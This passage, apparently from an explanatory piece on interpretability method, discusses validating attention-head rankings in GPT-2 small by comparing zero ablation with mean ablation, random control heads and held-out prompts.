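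Checks that use only zero ablation can't replace this comparison. Huang recommends testing the most important heads on new prompts, comparing them with matched random heads, and choosing a measure that can still change, such as log-probability, instead of an accuracy already near its floor. In GPT-2 small, the rankings of all 144 heads on two sets of prompts had a rank correlation of 0.974. This is good evidence that the ranking is not noise. But zeroing removes the same constant from a head on both sets, so any error this causes would appear in both rankings.

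The second ablation should also be run on the random controls, since in the grammar experiment their results changed more than those of the selected units. It is most convincing when it wasn't used to choose the components. Bair and colleagues chose heads using zero ablation and confirmed them using mean ablation. Nur'aini and colleagues used mean ablation to choose and prune their circuit, then found that the circuit's advantage depended partly on using that method.
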